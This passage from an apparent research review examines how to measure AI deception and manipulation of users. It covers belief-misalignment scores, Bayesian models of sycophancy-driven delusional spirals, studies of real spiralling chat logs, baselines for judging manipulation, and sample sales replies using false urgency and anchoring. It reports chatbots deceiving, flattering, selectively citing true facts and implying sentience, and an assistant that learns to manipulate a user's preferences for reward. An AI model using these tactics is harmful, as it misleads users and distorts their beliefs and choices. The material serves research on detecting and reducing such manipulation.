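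The measure can register a misleading truth, which a count of false statements would miss. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples, a seller truthfully mentions that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer wrongly assumes that it also has many bedrooms. If the number of bedrooms is on the list of facts, the score goes up. A lie that the buyer doesn't believe leaves the score at zero. A lie can also lower the score, as when a seller calls a small house big and the buyer correctly infers that it has plenty of bedrooms. Abdulhai and colleagues left such linked facts out of their experiments because human annotators would have found them hard to judge.

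They also give an example without any linked facts. A customer asks a support agent whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The agent never makes a clearly false claim, so the counts of deceptive statements are zero, but the customer ends up wrong about three of the laptop's five features.

To test the measure, Abdulhai and colleagues generated conversations between language models in four settings: selling a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and bargaining over a set of objects. Another model estimated what the listener believed. Twenty people then rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5.

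| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Movement of belief away from the truth | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | Movement of belief in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of utterances that a model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of utterances that a model judges false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A model's rating of each utterance from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

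Both measures based on the listener's beliefs did better than the three based on the speaker's words. The test used only 60 conversations, so the gap between the top two measures could be due to chance. It compares the measure with what onlookers consider deceptive, so it doesn't show that the estimated beliefs match what a human buyer would have believed.

### Rates of deception and the effect of retraining

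Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models deceived in about 26% of turns without being told to. This figure matches the average deception count over the four settings, so it seems to come from a model's judgment of individual utterances rather than from belief misalignment. They also report a rate of 43% for models trained with RLHF.

Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the belief-misalignment scores to run from 0 to 1, so the average of 0.41 is not a rate. Before rescaling, scores for the house sale ran from about −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that left the buyer's accuracy unchanged would score about 0.67. The house-sale average of 0.42 would then mean that buyers, on average, ended up closer to the truth than they began.

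Instructions also had odd effects. In the house sale, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.68 by default, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Blunt lies may mislead this kind of listener less than ordinary sales talk does, or the estimates of the listener's beliefs may be unreliable. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models told to be honest may overcorrect, and leave the question to future work.

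Abdulhai and colleagues then used the measure as a training signal, rewarding Llama-3.1-8B for keeping belief misalignment low in reinforcement learning over whole house-sale conversations. The retrained model scored 0.11, against 0.49 for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. They describe this difference as a 77.6% reduction in deception. The percentage means little unless zero on the rescaled measure represents no deception, but the drop is large either way. The retrained model also scored lower on task success, at 0.40 against 0.53. They don't consider this a significant sacrifice, though the score is about a quarter lower.

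The retrained model's test used the same measure as its training. Carroll and colleagues likewise scored the penalised recommenders on the objective used to train them. The retrained model may have learned to inform the listener, or it may have learned to write in ways that lead another language model to attribute accurate beliefs to the listener. Only a test on people could distinguish these possibilities.

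### What a single number leaves out

A rating of one statement doesn't record changes in the beliefs that support it. Someone's view that social media are making people stupid might rest on a belief that short videos reduce attention spans. A conversation could establish the belief about attention without changing the rating of the main statement, and a later argument could then build on that belief. For one of their debate topics, Moore and colleagues had 76 people rate the supporting beliefs as well as the main statement, before and after the conversation. Their maps of such beliefs contain between three and four supporting beliefs per statement on average, and someone still has to select these in advance.

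The measures also omit salience, meaning how readily a consideration comes to mind. A user could correctly answer that one laptop in ten needs a repair after reading either the reassuring or the protective reply about the warranty. The belief shift and the belief misalignment would then be the same for both replies, even though the protective wording sold more warranties in that example. The real-stakes choice would show the difference in sales but wouldn't explain it.

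A conversation can also change what a person cares about, and measuring beliefs instead of preferences misses this kind of influence. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' sample conversations, a seller is truthful about every feature of a house, and the conversation scores −0.667, which is very honest. The seller also suggests that the quiet neighbourhood "might be a great plus for you". The buyer replies that they want a neighbourhood that isn't quiet, and turns the house down. If the remark had worked, the buyer would have wanted something new while believing only true things, and the score would have stayed the same.

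### How long shifts last

Moore and colleagues, Shen and colleagues and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* all collected their final ratings in the same session as the conversation. A delayed follow-up asks the same people the same question days or weeks later. By then many have forgotten their earlier answers, so a shift that remains is less likely to be politeness. The control group has to return too. Suppose ratings rise by 10 points in the group that talked to the model and by 2 in the control group, and a month later are 6 and 3 points above where they started. The first group has kept more than half of its shift, but the effect of the conversation has fallen from 8 points to 3. Dropout also complicates the result if the people who don't return differ from those who do.

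The evidence for lasting shifts comes from Costello and colleagues (2024), who had an AI argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Moore and colleagues cite this work for effects that lasted weeks, and Shen and colleagues cite it for shifts that persisted after the AI adviser had gone. Those conversations gave people reasons and evidence, which they could remember and check. A shift produced by false urgency or clever framing may not last as long. In Moore and colleagues' own data, the people who moved most had drifted partway back before the conversation ended.

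How long a shift in belief has to last depends on what the system gains from it. A shop needs the customer to believe in the warranty only until they pay, but a political campaign needs its effect to last until election day. A flip from 48 to 52 is especially fragile, because a drift back of three points undoes it.

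## Can conversation mislead a perfectly rational user?

Definitions of manipulation based on bounded rationality require both a change in the person and a predictable error that produced it. A shift in someone's belief doesn't by itself show that they reasoned badly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot leads some users to near-certainty about something false, even though they follow the laws of probability perfectly.

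The paper uses the term "delusional spiralling" for long chatbot conversations that leave people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. It cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, a support organisation. In one case, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. Many people blame sycophancy, which is encouraged by training on human approval. The paper uses a formal model to test whether sycophancy could cause spiralling even in a user whose reasoning has no weaknesses.

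### The four steps of a round

The user is unsure about a single question, such as whether vaccines are safe. H is 1 if they are safe and 0 if they are dangerous, and the true value is always 1. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws a few facts that bear on the question, rather like the day's headlines. In the simulations it draws two, and each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
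3. The chatbot reports one fact. An *impartial* reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A *sycophantic* reply makes whichever claim would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, whether or not the claim is true.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for updating on new evidence.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues take a rough estimate for leading chatbots, 50% to 70%, from an earlier study. The chatbot does not aim to convince anyone, and if the user voices the opposite opinion in the next round, a sycophantic reply supports that opinion instead. A *catastrophic delusional spiral* occurs if the user becomes at least 99% confident in the falsehood within the 100-round conversation.

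### Twelve messages to near-certainty

The first user in the model is naive and takes every reply to be impartial. A claim that points to danger is then 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so:

new odds of danger = old odds × (3/5) / (2/5) = old odds × 1.5

A reassuring message divides the user's odds of danger by 1.5. A user who starts at 50% has odds of 1, and one misleading message raises their belief in the danger to 60%. When misleading messages outnumber reassuring ones by eleven, the odds are about 86 to 1, or 98.9%. One more misleading message raises them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%, which counts as catastrophic.

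Each update is correct given what the user assumes about the chatbot. The trouble comes from the loop between belief and evidence. If the user believes the falsehood with probability p, the chance that the next message supports it is:

π × p + (1 − π) × 2/5

With an impartial chatbot, this chance stays at 40% whatever the user believes, and the user usually ends up believing the truth. With π at 0.5, the chance exceeds one half once p is above 60%, and a single misleading message is enough to bring the user to 60%.

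Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Impartial chatbots (π = 0) almost never caused a catastrophic spiral (with these settings the chance can't exceed (2/3)^12, or 0.8%). Spirals were significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and they occurred in 50% of conversations at π = 1, where the facts no longer affect the replies and users are equally likely to become certain of the truth or of the falsehood.

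A sycophantic chatbot in this version also makes things up, so false information in general might be causing the spirals. To check, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made random claims just as often, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every rate above zero. Random claims don't follow the user's belief, so they don't amplify an early mistake.

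### A sycophant that never lies

One proposed remedy is to make chatbots truthful, for instance by having them look up and cite sources. The model's truthful sycophant can report only facts it has drawn, but it chooses the one that best supports the user's view. Each fact has a 40% chance of being misleading, so an impartial reply would mention a misleading fact 40% of the time. With two facts to choose from, the chance that at least one is misleading rises to 64%, since 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64.

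Truthfulness raises the threshold above which the next reply is more likely to strengthen the user's false belief than to weaken it. For a naive user, the model's settings imply the following thresholds.

| Sycophancy rate | Chatbot that can invent facts | Truthful chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no threshold | no threshold |
| 0.5 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% |

In the simulations, the truthful chatbot caused fewer spirals than the one that could lie, but its spiral rate still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1. Someone checking each of the truthful chatbot's statements would find no falsehoods.

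### A user who knows about sycophancy

The second remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues model an informed user who knows exactly how sycophantic replies work but not how often this chatbot gives them. This user starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and learns about the rate and the facts together.

Such a user gives agreement less weight. Suppose they knew that π was 0.5 and had just said that vaccines are dangerous. If the chatbot can invent facts, it would agree 80% of the time if they were right and 70% if they were wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.14, so it takes 35 net messages of this kind to raise the user's confidence from 50% to 99%. If the chatbot is truthful, the corresponding figures are 72% and 52%, so agreement multiplies the odds by about 1.38 and 15 messages are enough.

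The warning helped a great deal in the simulations but didn't eliminate the effect. When the chatbot could invent facts, informed users still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot if the sycophancy rate, π, was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of π, the sycophancy was easy to notice and users spiralled less often. With a truthful sycophant, spiralling kept increasing with π and was significantly above the baseline from 0.2 upwards. The truthful sycophant was more dangerous for informed users, probably because bias is harder to detect in selected facts than in invented ones.

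Probability theory limits how large this effect can be. A person who starts at even odds and has a correct model of the speaker has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. For the informed user, this limit applies to the average over all the sycophancy rates they considered possible, so the chance can exceed the limit at some rates only if it is below the limit at others. The "ideal Bayesians" of the paper's title are therefore in serious danger only when they wrongly think the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increases are small, but argue that a small increase still matters when a billion people use chatbots.

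A warning may help real users less than it helps the informed user. Torres and Allan Brooks, whose case is well known, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they kept getting worse.

### Does manipulation need irrationality?

The naive user is unbiased and calculates correctly, so the chatbot's behavior would not count as manipulation under a definition that requires the system to exploit irrationality. Yet the user may end up 99% sure of something false that an impartial chatbot would almost never have led them to believe.

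A defender of the definition can reply that the naive user does make an error, because they take a flattering model to be impartial. This error is predictable, and bounded rationality covers limits of information as well as limits of reasoning. The reply works for the naive user, but it makes the definition much wider. Anyone who believes a competent liar is also wrong about the speaker. If that error is enough for manipulation, the definition no longer separates exploiting a weakness in someone's judgment from giving them bad information.

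The informed user is a harder case for this reply, because their model of the chatbot's strategy is correct. They don't know the sycophancy rate, but if that counts as a limit of information too, only someone who knew everything would be fully rational. Their error also isn't predictable in the required sense. Averaged over the rates they considered possible, no more than about one in a hundred informed users who reach 99% confidence is wrong, which is the error rate that 99% confidence allows. To count this case as manipulation, the defender would have to give up the idea that manipulation works through errors in a known direction.

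Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to the judge in Bayesian persuasion, a theory from the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and that a judge convicts anyone who is more likely guilty than not. Without further evidence, the judge would acquit everybody. A prosecutor arranges a test that comes back positive for all 30 guilty defendants and for 29 of the innocent ones, and tells the judge these figures. A defendant who tests positive has a 30/59, or 51%, chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 59. The judge reasons correctly throughout, yet the prosecutor gets nearly twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants.

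It's less clear that the judge was manipulated. The prosecutor concealed nothing, and on the view that Carroll and colleagues favour, manipulation probably requires covertness. The sycophantic chatbot's bias may be hidden, but the chatbot has no aim regarding what the user believes. Strictly, then, the model proves only that a rational person can be misled. The argument against the bounded-rationality definition is strongest for a system that gains if the user holds a particular belief and secretly selects true evidence for it. The user may reason as well as anyone could with the evidence they have. Comparing the system with an impartial speaker would classify this as manipulation without requiring a flaw in the user's reasoning, though whether rational updating is the right standard is a separate question.

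### What the model leaves out

The model's user starts at 50%, which suits doubt about vaccines better than the belief that one lives in a false universe. Someone who gives an idea a 1% chance voices it in only one round in a hundred, and in the other 99 a sycophant tells them they are right to reject it. Chandra and colleagues confirm that a user who starts out closer to the truth spirals less often. The model explains how a chatbot could lead an undecided user to the wrong answer, but something else has to make an outlandish idea seem plausible first.

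The user's own leanings are one possible cause. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later mathematical model that adds prior biases and a liking for flattery. In this model, the user's opinion can settle in either of two stable positions, one of them delusional. These additions make the user more realistic, but they also bring back the weaknesses that the Bayesian model had removed.

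The single rate π also combines several behaviours. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) distinguishes between accepting the user's premises, hedging instead of giving clear guidance, and offering emotional validation. Only the first resembles a sycophantic reply in the model. Whether validation is safe depends heavily on context. Among the study's open-source models, 73–81% of validating turns in delusional conversations counted as unsafe, compared with 28–38% in matched conversations about distress alone.

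A chatbot can also behave this way without seeking approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models defer to a user's false claims because they revise their answers in light of new information, which is useful, but give the user's word too much weight. Models deferred even when no approval was at stake. If the paper's explanation is right, lowering π could make a chatbot worse at accepting correct information from its users.

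### Tests on people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, independently reached a similar result and tested it. Their chatbot generates examples as if the user's guess were true, whereas the chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model picks the most flattering claim. The average belief across many users does not change, but each user grows increasingly certain of their own first guess. The proof does not require confirmation bias, only that the user treats the examples as a fair sample.

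In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sequences of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2", and a sequence like 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the actual rule. Over three rounds, participants gave a guess and said how confident they were in it, and an AI agent based on GPT-5.1 showed them new sequences.

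| How the AI chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random among even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The confirming AI was instructed to show only sequences that obeyed the real rule, so it is a close counterpart of the truthful sycophant. Its users became more confident, but few found the answer. The uninstructed AI had similar results, which suggests that confirming a guess is close to its normal behaviour. Some comparisons are weak, however. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences wasn't statistically significant, and 16.1% of people in the random group gave no final confidence rating, against 1.8% in the confirming group. The task was also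 abstract, with nothing at stake, and it can't show whether participants reasoned like Bayesians or had biases of their own.

A much broader experiment suggests the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investments, charitable giving and forecasts. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some talked to an AI before choosing while others did not. The AI was measurably sycophantic and offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82.3% had expected the AI to move those choices further apart.

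Conlon and Schwardmann think that the AI's useful information outweighed its flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, the AI made people more accurate. A reply in the Bayesian model contains only one fact, so a sycophantic reply can't also include a fact for the other side, whereas a real reply can flatter the user and still mention a consideration they had missed. The experiment still supports the claim that sycophancy pushes people towards their starting view. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI more sycophantic, it brought people's views together less, though they ended up no further apart than they would have without a conversation. These are average effects on ordinary decisions, so they don't show what happens to a few people over thousands of messages.

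### Real conversations that spiralled

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied such people directly, using chat logs with 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. A language model labeled each message using a set of 28 codes, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters in 77.9% of the 560 judgments checked.

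The paper reports sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in the logs in one place and more than 70% in another, where it averages over participants. Neither figure is an estimate of π, because the category includes summaries that merely restate what the user wrote. These made up 36.3% of chatbot messages and would give a Bayesian no new evidence. Other codes match the model more closely. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and it sometimes explained away evidence against them.

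The logs also contain much that the Bayesian model leaves out. Every user treated the chatbot as a person and expressed affection for it, and the chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages. After messages that expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long. The simulated user in the model always talks for 100 rounds. A real user's bond with the chatbot may determine whether a conversation lasts long enough to spiral, although Moore and colleagues report only correlations and have no comparison group of unharmed users.

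In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, used these logs to study who influences whom. They fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds of further ones, and this effect fades over time. A version in which the chatbot influences the user fitted much better than one in which it only echoes the user. This supports the loop at the centre of Chandra and colleagues' model. The table gives the average influence along each path, converted from log-odds into a multiplier on the odds of a delusional message.

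| Path of influence | Average factor |
|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.5 |
| User's earlier messages to user | 1.5 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages to chatbot | 3.0 |

The strongest influence Mehta and colleagues found was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Users had a sharp but brief effect on the chatbot, which then sustained the delusion by staying consistent with what it had already written. The Bayesian model leaves this influence out, because its chatbot has no memory and responds only to the user's latest opinion. Mehta and colleagues can't establish cause, because an experiment that induced delusions would be unethical and an unmeasured factor could affect both the user and the chatbot. Human raters also confirmed only about two-thirds of the user messages that the software flagged as delusional. If the pattern is real, stopping a chatbot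 from flattering users would not be enough, since it could still sustain a false belief by staying consistent with its earlier messages.

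## Which baseline separates manipulation from ordinary learning?

A chatbot influences its user both when it sustains a false belief and when it explains a tax form well. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion by process, because manipulation works in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They concede that this distinction is hard to sustain in practice because one conversation can contain both. For example, a fitness coach might cite the proven benefits of exercise and also shame a client about their body. The word "degrade" also implies a comparison, so a formal definition has to specify what the conversation made worse and the baseline for judging that.

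Suppose everyone in a group of users puts the chance that a congestion charge would reduce traffic in their city at 50%. A chatbot argues for the charge, and their estimates then average 75%. A similar group that has no conversation drifts to 52% over the same period. A third group reads the chatbot's case on printed cards and reaches 58%. Someone who weighed the chatbot's evidence correctly would reach 60%. In this invented example, the excess attributed to the chatbot ranges from 15 to 25 points, depending on which of the other four figures is used as the baseline.

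| Baseline | Belief under the baseline | Excess | What someone has to supply | Explicit human model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 50 | 25 | A rating before the conversation | No |
| Drift without a conversation | 52 | 23 | A control group | No |
| The same case on static cards | 58 | 17 | A group that reads the cards | No |
| Informed deliberation | not known | not known | A deliberative poll on the charge | No |
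| The truth | not known | not known | The real effect of the charge | No |
| Ideal update on the evidence | 60 | 15 | The weight of the evidence and the strength of earlier beliefs | Yes |
| The user's later endorsement | none | none | A follow-up question | Only to discount approval that the influence produced |

### Starting belief and drift

Using the starting belief as the baseline attributes every change to the system. In their 2023 review, Carroll and colleagues object that people change without being manipulated, and that many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed. This baseline can also attribute changes to a system that argued against them. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that participants' stance moved in the opposite direction to the AI's in 19.3% of cases, and some participants abandoned a view the AI had supported. The baseline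 also misses influence that prevents a change. If a chatbot talks someone out of reading a good report, and so keeps their belief at 50, the excess is zero.

Comparison with a control group that doesn't have the conversation removes changes that would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues used the same idea when they estimated natural preference shifts for recommender systems. If people are assigned at random, the comparison requires no theory of how beliefs change. However, it measures the effect on a group, because no individual can both have the conversation and not have it.

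The definition also has to specify what would happen without the system. For a recommender, Carroll and colleagues list a random feed, a reverse chronological one, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. For a chatbot, the alternatives might be no advice, a web search or another chatbot. If the users would otherwise have consulted a rival that moved them to 80, the excess in the example would be −5 instead of 23. Choosing the alternative also involves a value judgment, since people left alone might become more polarised, and using that drift as the baseline would count the polarisation as neutral. Even a well-chosen control group can't separate learning from manipulation, because a balanced and accurate explanation that moved people from 50 to 75 would have the same 23-point excess as a misleading one.

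### The same case on cards

Giving a third group the arguments on written cards controls for some of the content. If the cards contain exactly the chatbot's case, the remaining 17 points are what the conversation added, through the chatbot's wording, its answers to questions or the rapport it built. This baseline can also be measured with an experiment alone.

In practice, it is difficult to keep the content the same in the baseline and the conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* used six prewritten cards for each policy, while the model composed its own replies. Both argued for one side. If a set of cards and a chatbot leave out the same unfavourable study, the baseline already includes the effect of that omission, so the excess over the baseline does not show it. Static cards are therefore a poor baseline for detecting selective truths.

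The excess also depends on how persuasive the cards are. For health, the researchers presented the cards as reviews from focus groups, three praising one supplement and three criticising the other. These cards were unusually effective, which the researchers think may partly explain why the model seemed less effective on health than on other subjects. In the congestion example, more persuasive cards that brought readers to 70 would reduce the excess from 17 points to 5, even though the chatbot behaved the same way.

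Beneficial persuasion is also a problem. A good teacher usually does better than a leaflet because the teacher can find out what a student has misunderstood. If the leaflet is the baseline, all of that improvement counts as excess. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can include honest persuasion as well as manipulation.

### Informed deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares conversation with deliberative polling, which many people consider a legitimate way to change minds. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens rates a set of proposals, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the proposals in small groups, questions competing experts and then rates the proposals again. People who agree that this process is fair can accept it as a standard without agreeing on which way opinion should move.

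The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. One proposal was to give every adult $1,000 a month, and others concerned how predictable chatbots should be. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed the proposals with the model, which had no instruction to persuade. The rest talked to it about travel.

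For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift after the conversations with the average shift in the original poll. The two shifts were positively associated for questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and about chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no such association in the travel group, so merely using a chatbot or answering the questions twice doesn't explain the result.

The correlation is evidence about the direction of influence more than its size, because it would have been the same if every conversation had moved people twice as far. To calculate an excess for the congestion charge, someone would have to hold a deliberative poll on it. If the poll's participants ended at 70, the chatbot's excess would be 5 points, and if they ended at 45, the chatbot would have moved its users in the opposite direction from deliberation.

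Averages can also match while the effects on individuals differ. The standard deviation of opinions on the 0–10 scale grew by about 0.1 after the conversations, whereas it had shrunk by 0.13 in the polls. The growth was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans had also narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls, but it was almost unchanged after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but did not test this.

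The deliberation standard needs no explicit human model because real people do the deliberating. It works for contested questions, but only while the polls are up to date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant information had changed within a few years. Experts also choose what goes into the briefings, so any important omission becomes part of the standard. A chatbot that supplied the missing facts might move people away from the poll result and therefore look harmful. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a model's influence could sometimes be better than a poll's. They recommend investigating large differences one by one and advise against training models to match the polls.

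### The truth

Belief misalignment uses the truth as its baseline, which requires someone to know the right answer. To find out whether the congestion charge works, a city would have to introduce it, measure the traffic and estimate how much there would have been without it. The users' 25-point shift brought them closer to the truth if the charge works and took them further from it if it doesn't.

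The chatbot's methods are the same in both cases, so this baseline is better suited to measuring harm than to identifying manipulation. A chatbot scores well on it by frightening people into a correct belief, and badly if it honestly reports the best available evidence but that evidence turns out to be misleading. El-Sayed and colleagues make a similar point about outcomes with the example of a person who has good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but cannot know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. This baseline also cannot settle contested questions, such as whether the charge is fair.

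### An ideal update on the evidence

The ideal update is the change in belief that the laws of probability justify, given the evidence in the conversation. Suppose the chatbot's only evidence is a true report that traffic fell after another city introduced a charge. If such a report is 1.5 times as likely when charges work as when they don't, users who start at 50% should end at 60%, just as one message moved the naive user in the vaccine example. Users who end at 75% have updated as if the report were 3 times as likely when charges work. This baseline can divide the change in belief from a mixed conversation, like the fitness coach's, into a part that the evidence supports (10 points in the traffic example) and a part that it doesn't (15 points). It is also the closest match to a definition based on bounded rationality, because a predictable departure from the ideal update is a predictable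 error.

The 15 points could still have a cause other than manipulation, since some people overreact to evidence from any source. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compares changes in people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy with the ideal changes. A slope of 1 means people update rationally, a lower slope means they are too cautious, and a higher slope means they overreact. In the congestion example, the users' slope is 25/10, or 2.5. But people who read the same case on static cards reached only 58, slightly less than the evidence justified. A general tendency to overreact is therefore an unlikely explanation, and something in the conversation probably caused the excess.

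Calculating an ideal update requires an explicit model, including how firmly people held their earlier beliefs. For beliefs about an AI's accuracy, a common formula is:

ideal belief = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here *p* is the person's starting belief that the AI will be right, and *c* and *f* are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers they then see. *S* is the strength of the starting belief, expressed as a number of earlier observations. Suppose someone starts at 50% and sees four correct answers. The ideal belief is 72% if *S* is 5, 64% if it is 10, and 58% if it is 20. A person who reports 68% has underreacted if *S* is 5 and overreacted if it is 10 or 20.

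*Belief Updating and Delegation* estimates the strength of each starting belief from how much participants expect a single correct or incorrect answer to change that belief. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) sets this strength at 10 for some participants and repeats its analysis with 5 and 20 to check whether the choice affects the results. An argument about traffic is harder to model than a series of right and wrong answers, because someone also has to decide how strongly each argument supports its conclusion.

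Weaker tests avoid some of these assumptions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) checks whether average beliefs move towards an AI's recommendation or stay the same, and whether people with higher starting beliefs also have higher final ones. Participants' answers were consistent with both conditions. However, users who jumped from 50 to 99 because of one report would also meet them, so such tests can't measure excess belief change.

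Selective truths are the hardest case for ideal updating. Suppose each report has a 60% chance of being favourable if charges work and a 40% chance if they don't, and the chatbot shows a favourable report whenever it has one. The ideal belief depends on what the listener knows about how the chatbot chooses reports.

| What the ideal listener knows | Ideal belief | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot picked a report at random | 60 | 15 |
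| It picked the more favourable of two reports | 57 | 18 |
| It picked the most favourable of ten reports | 50 | 25 |

A definition has to specify how much the ideal listener knows. If the ideal listener takes the report at face value, the influence of choosing which facts to report counts as justified. If the ideal listener knows the selection rule, ordinary users appear to reason badly even when they only lack information about the chatbot. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applies Bayesian persuasion, the theory behind the example of the prosecutor and the judge, to language models. The receiver in that theory is rational, so they update exactly as an ideal listener would, and the excess is zero however much the sender gains. An impartial speaker could serve as the baseline instead, but someone would have to list the available facts and decide which ones an impartial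 speaker would choose.

### The user's later endorsement

Another approach is to let users judge the change themselves. Carroll and colleagues propose asking people beforehand how they want to be influenced (for instance, how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month) and afterwards whether they approve of the change. They note that some of these wishes conflict with companies' interests.

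*Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies a version of this test to real conversations with chatbots. Its labelling rules count a change in someone's values as distortion if the user later rejects it and connects the regret to the AI, for example by saying the AI had "talked them into" a moral position. Regretting an action isn't enough, and neither is changing one's mind because of a therapist. If the connection to the AI is unclear, the label is "unknown" or "no". This approach requires no human model, but it detects only influence that the user has noticed and come to regret.

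The test fails when the influence produces the endorsement. In their 2024 work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with her unhealthy diet and approves of the assistant's influence, though her earlier self might have been horrified. Similarly, users whom a chatbot has misled about the congestion charge might say the conversation was informative, and they might be more grateful the more it misled them.

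Requiring approval beforehand as well would catch the case of the unhealthy diet, but it would also rule out influence that people value only afterwards, such as learning to love opera. A researcher could instead show users what the chatbot left out before asking whether they approve, though this helps only if the influence hasn't already changed how they judge that information. Discounting approval that the influence produced requires a human model to estimate what each user would have endorsed without it.

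## Can bias-exploiting techniques be detected in a model's replies?

Estimating what a user would have believed or endorsed without a chatbot requires data on people, and often a model of human behavior. Another approach needs only the chatbot's replies. Researchers list bias-exploiting techniques, which are ways of phrasing something that work through a known cognitive bias, and a person or a language model marks where a reply uses one. This measures the chatbot's propensity, or how often it uses such techniques, without measuring anyone's beliefs.

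El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output partly by its exploitation of biases and heuristics. Their list of features that make a model persuasive, grouped under six mechanisms, is a starting point for detection. The mechanism "altering the choice environment" covers anchoring, default options, decoys, framing around a reference point, and cherry-picking. Liu's overpriced "platinum package" is an example of a decoy. But the list also includes politeness and remembering what the user said earlier, which an honest adviser would use too, so detecting manipulation requires narrower labels.

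### From a bias to a label

*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) contains a codebook for nine "cognitive bias triggers" in news articles. Each entry gives a definition, the psychological mechanism, the signals to look for, an example that counts, one that doesn't, and a note on what separates them. For authority bias, one signal is a phrase such as "the science is settled". The credential has to replace evidence, so quoting an expert who reports the results of her own study doesn't count. Annotators mark the shortest span of text whose removal would eliminate the trigger.

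The same format works for techniques that a chatbot might use to sell something. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, define false urgency as groundless panic about time limits, scarcity or missed opportunities. Anchoring is the tendency of a number someone has just seen to pull their own estimate towards it. Suppose the shopping assistant that sells laptop warranties writes one of these invented replies:

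- **Reply A:** "This warranty is normally £150, but it's £60 for you. That price ends tonight, so decide now."
- **Reply B:** "This warranty is £60. The shop only sells it for 30 days after purchase, and your last day ends tonight, so decide now."

| | False urgency | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Span in reply A | "ends tonight, so decide now" | "normally £150" |
| Mechanism | Hurry leaves no time to compare | £150 makes £60 look cheap |
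| Condition for the label | The deadline is invented | Hardly anyone pays £150 |
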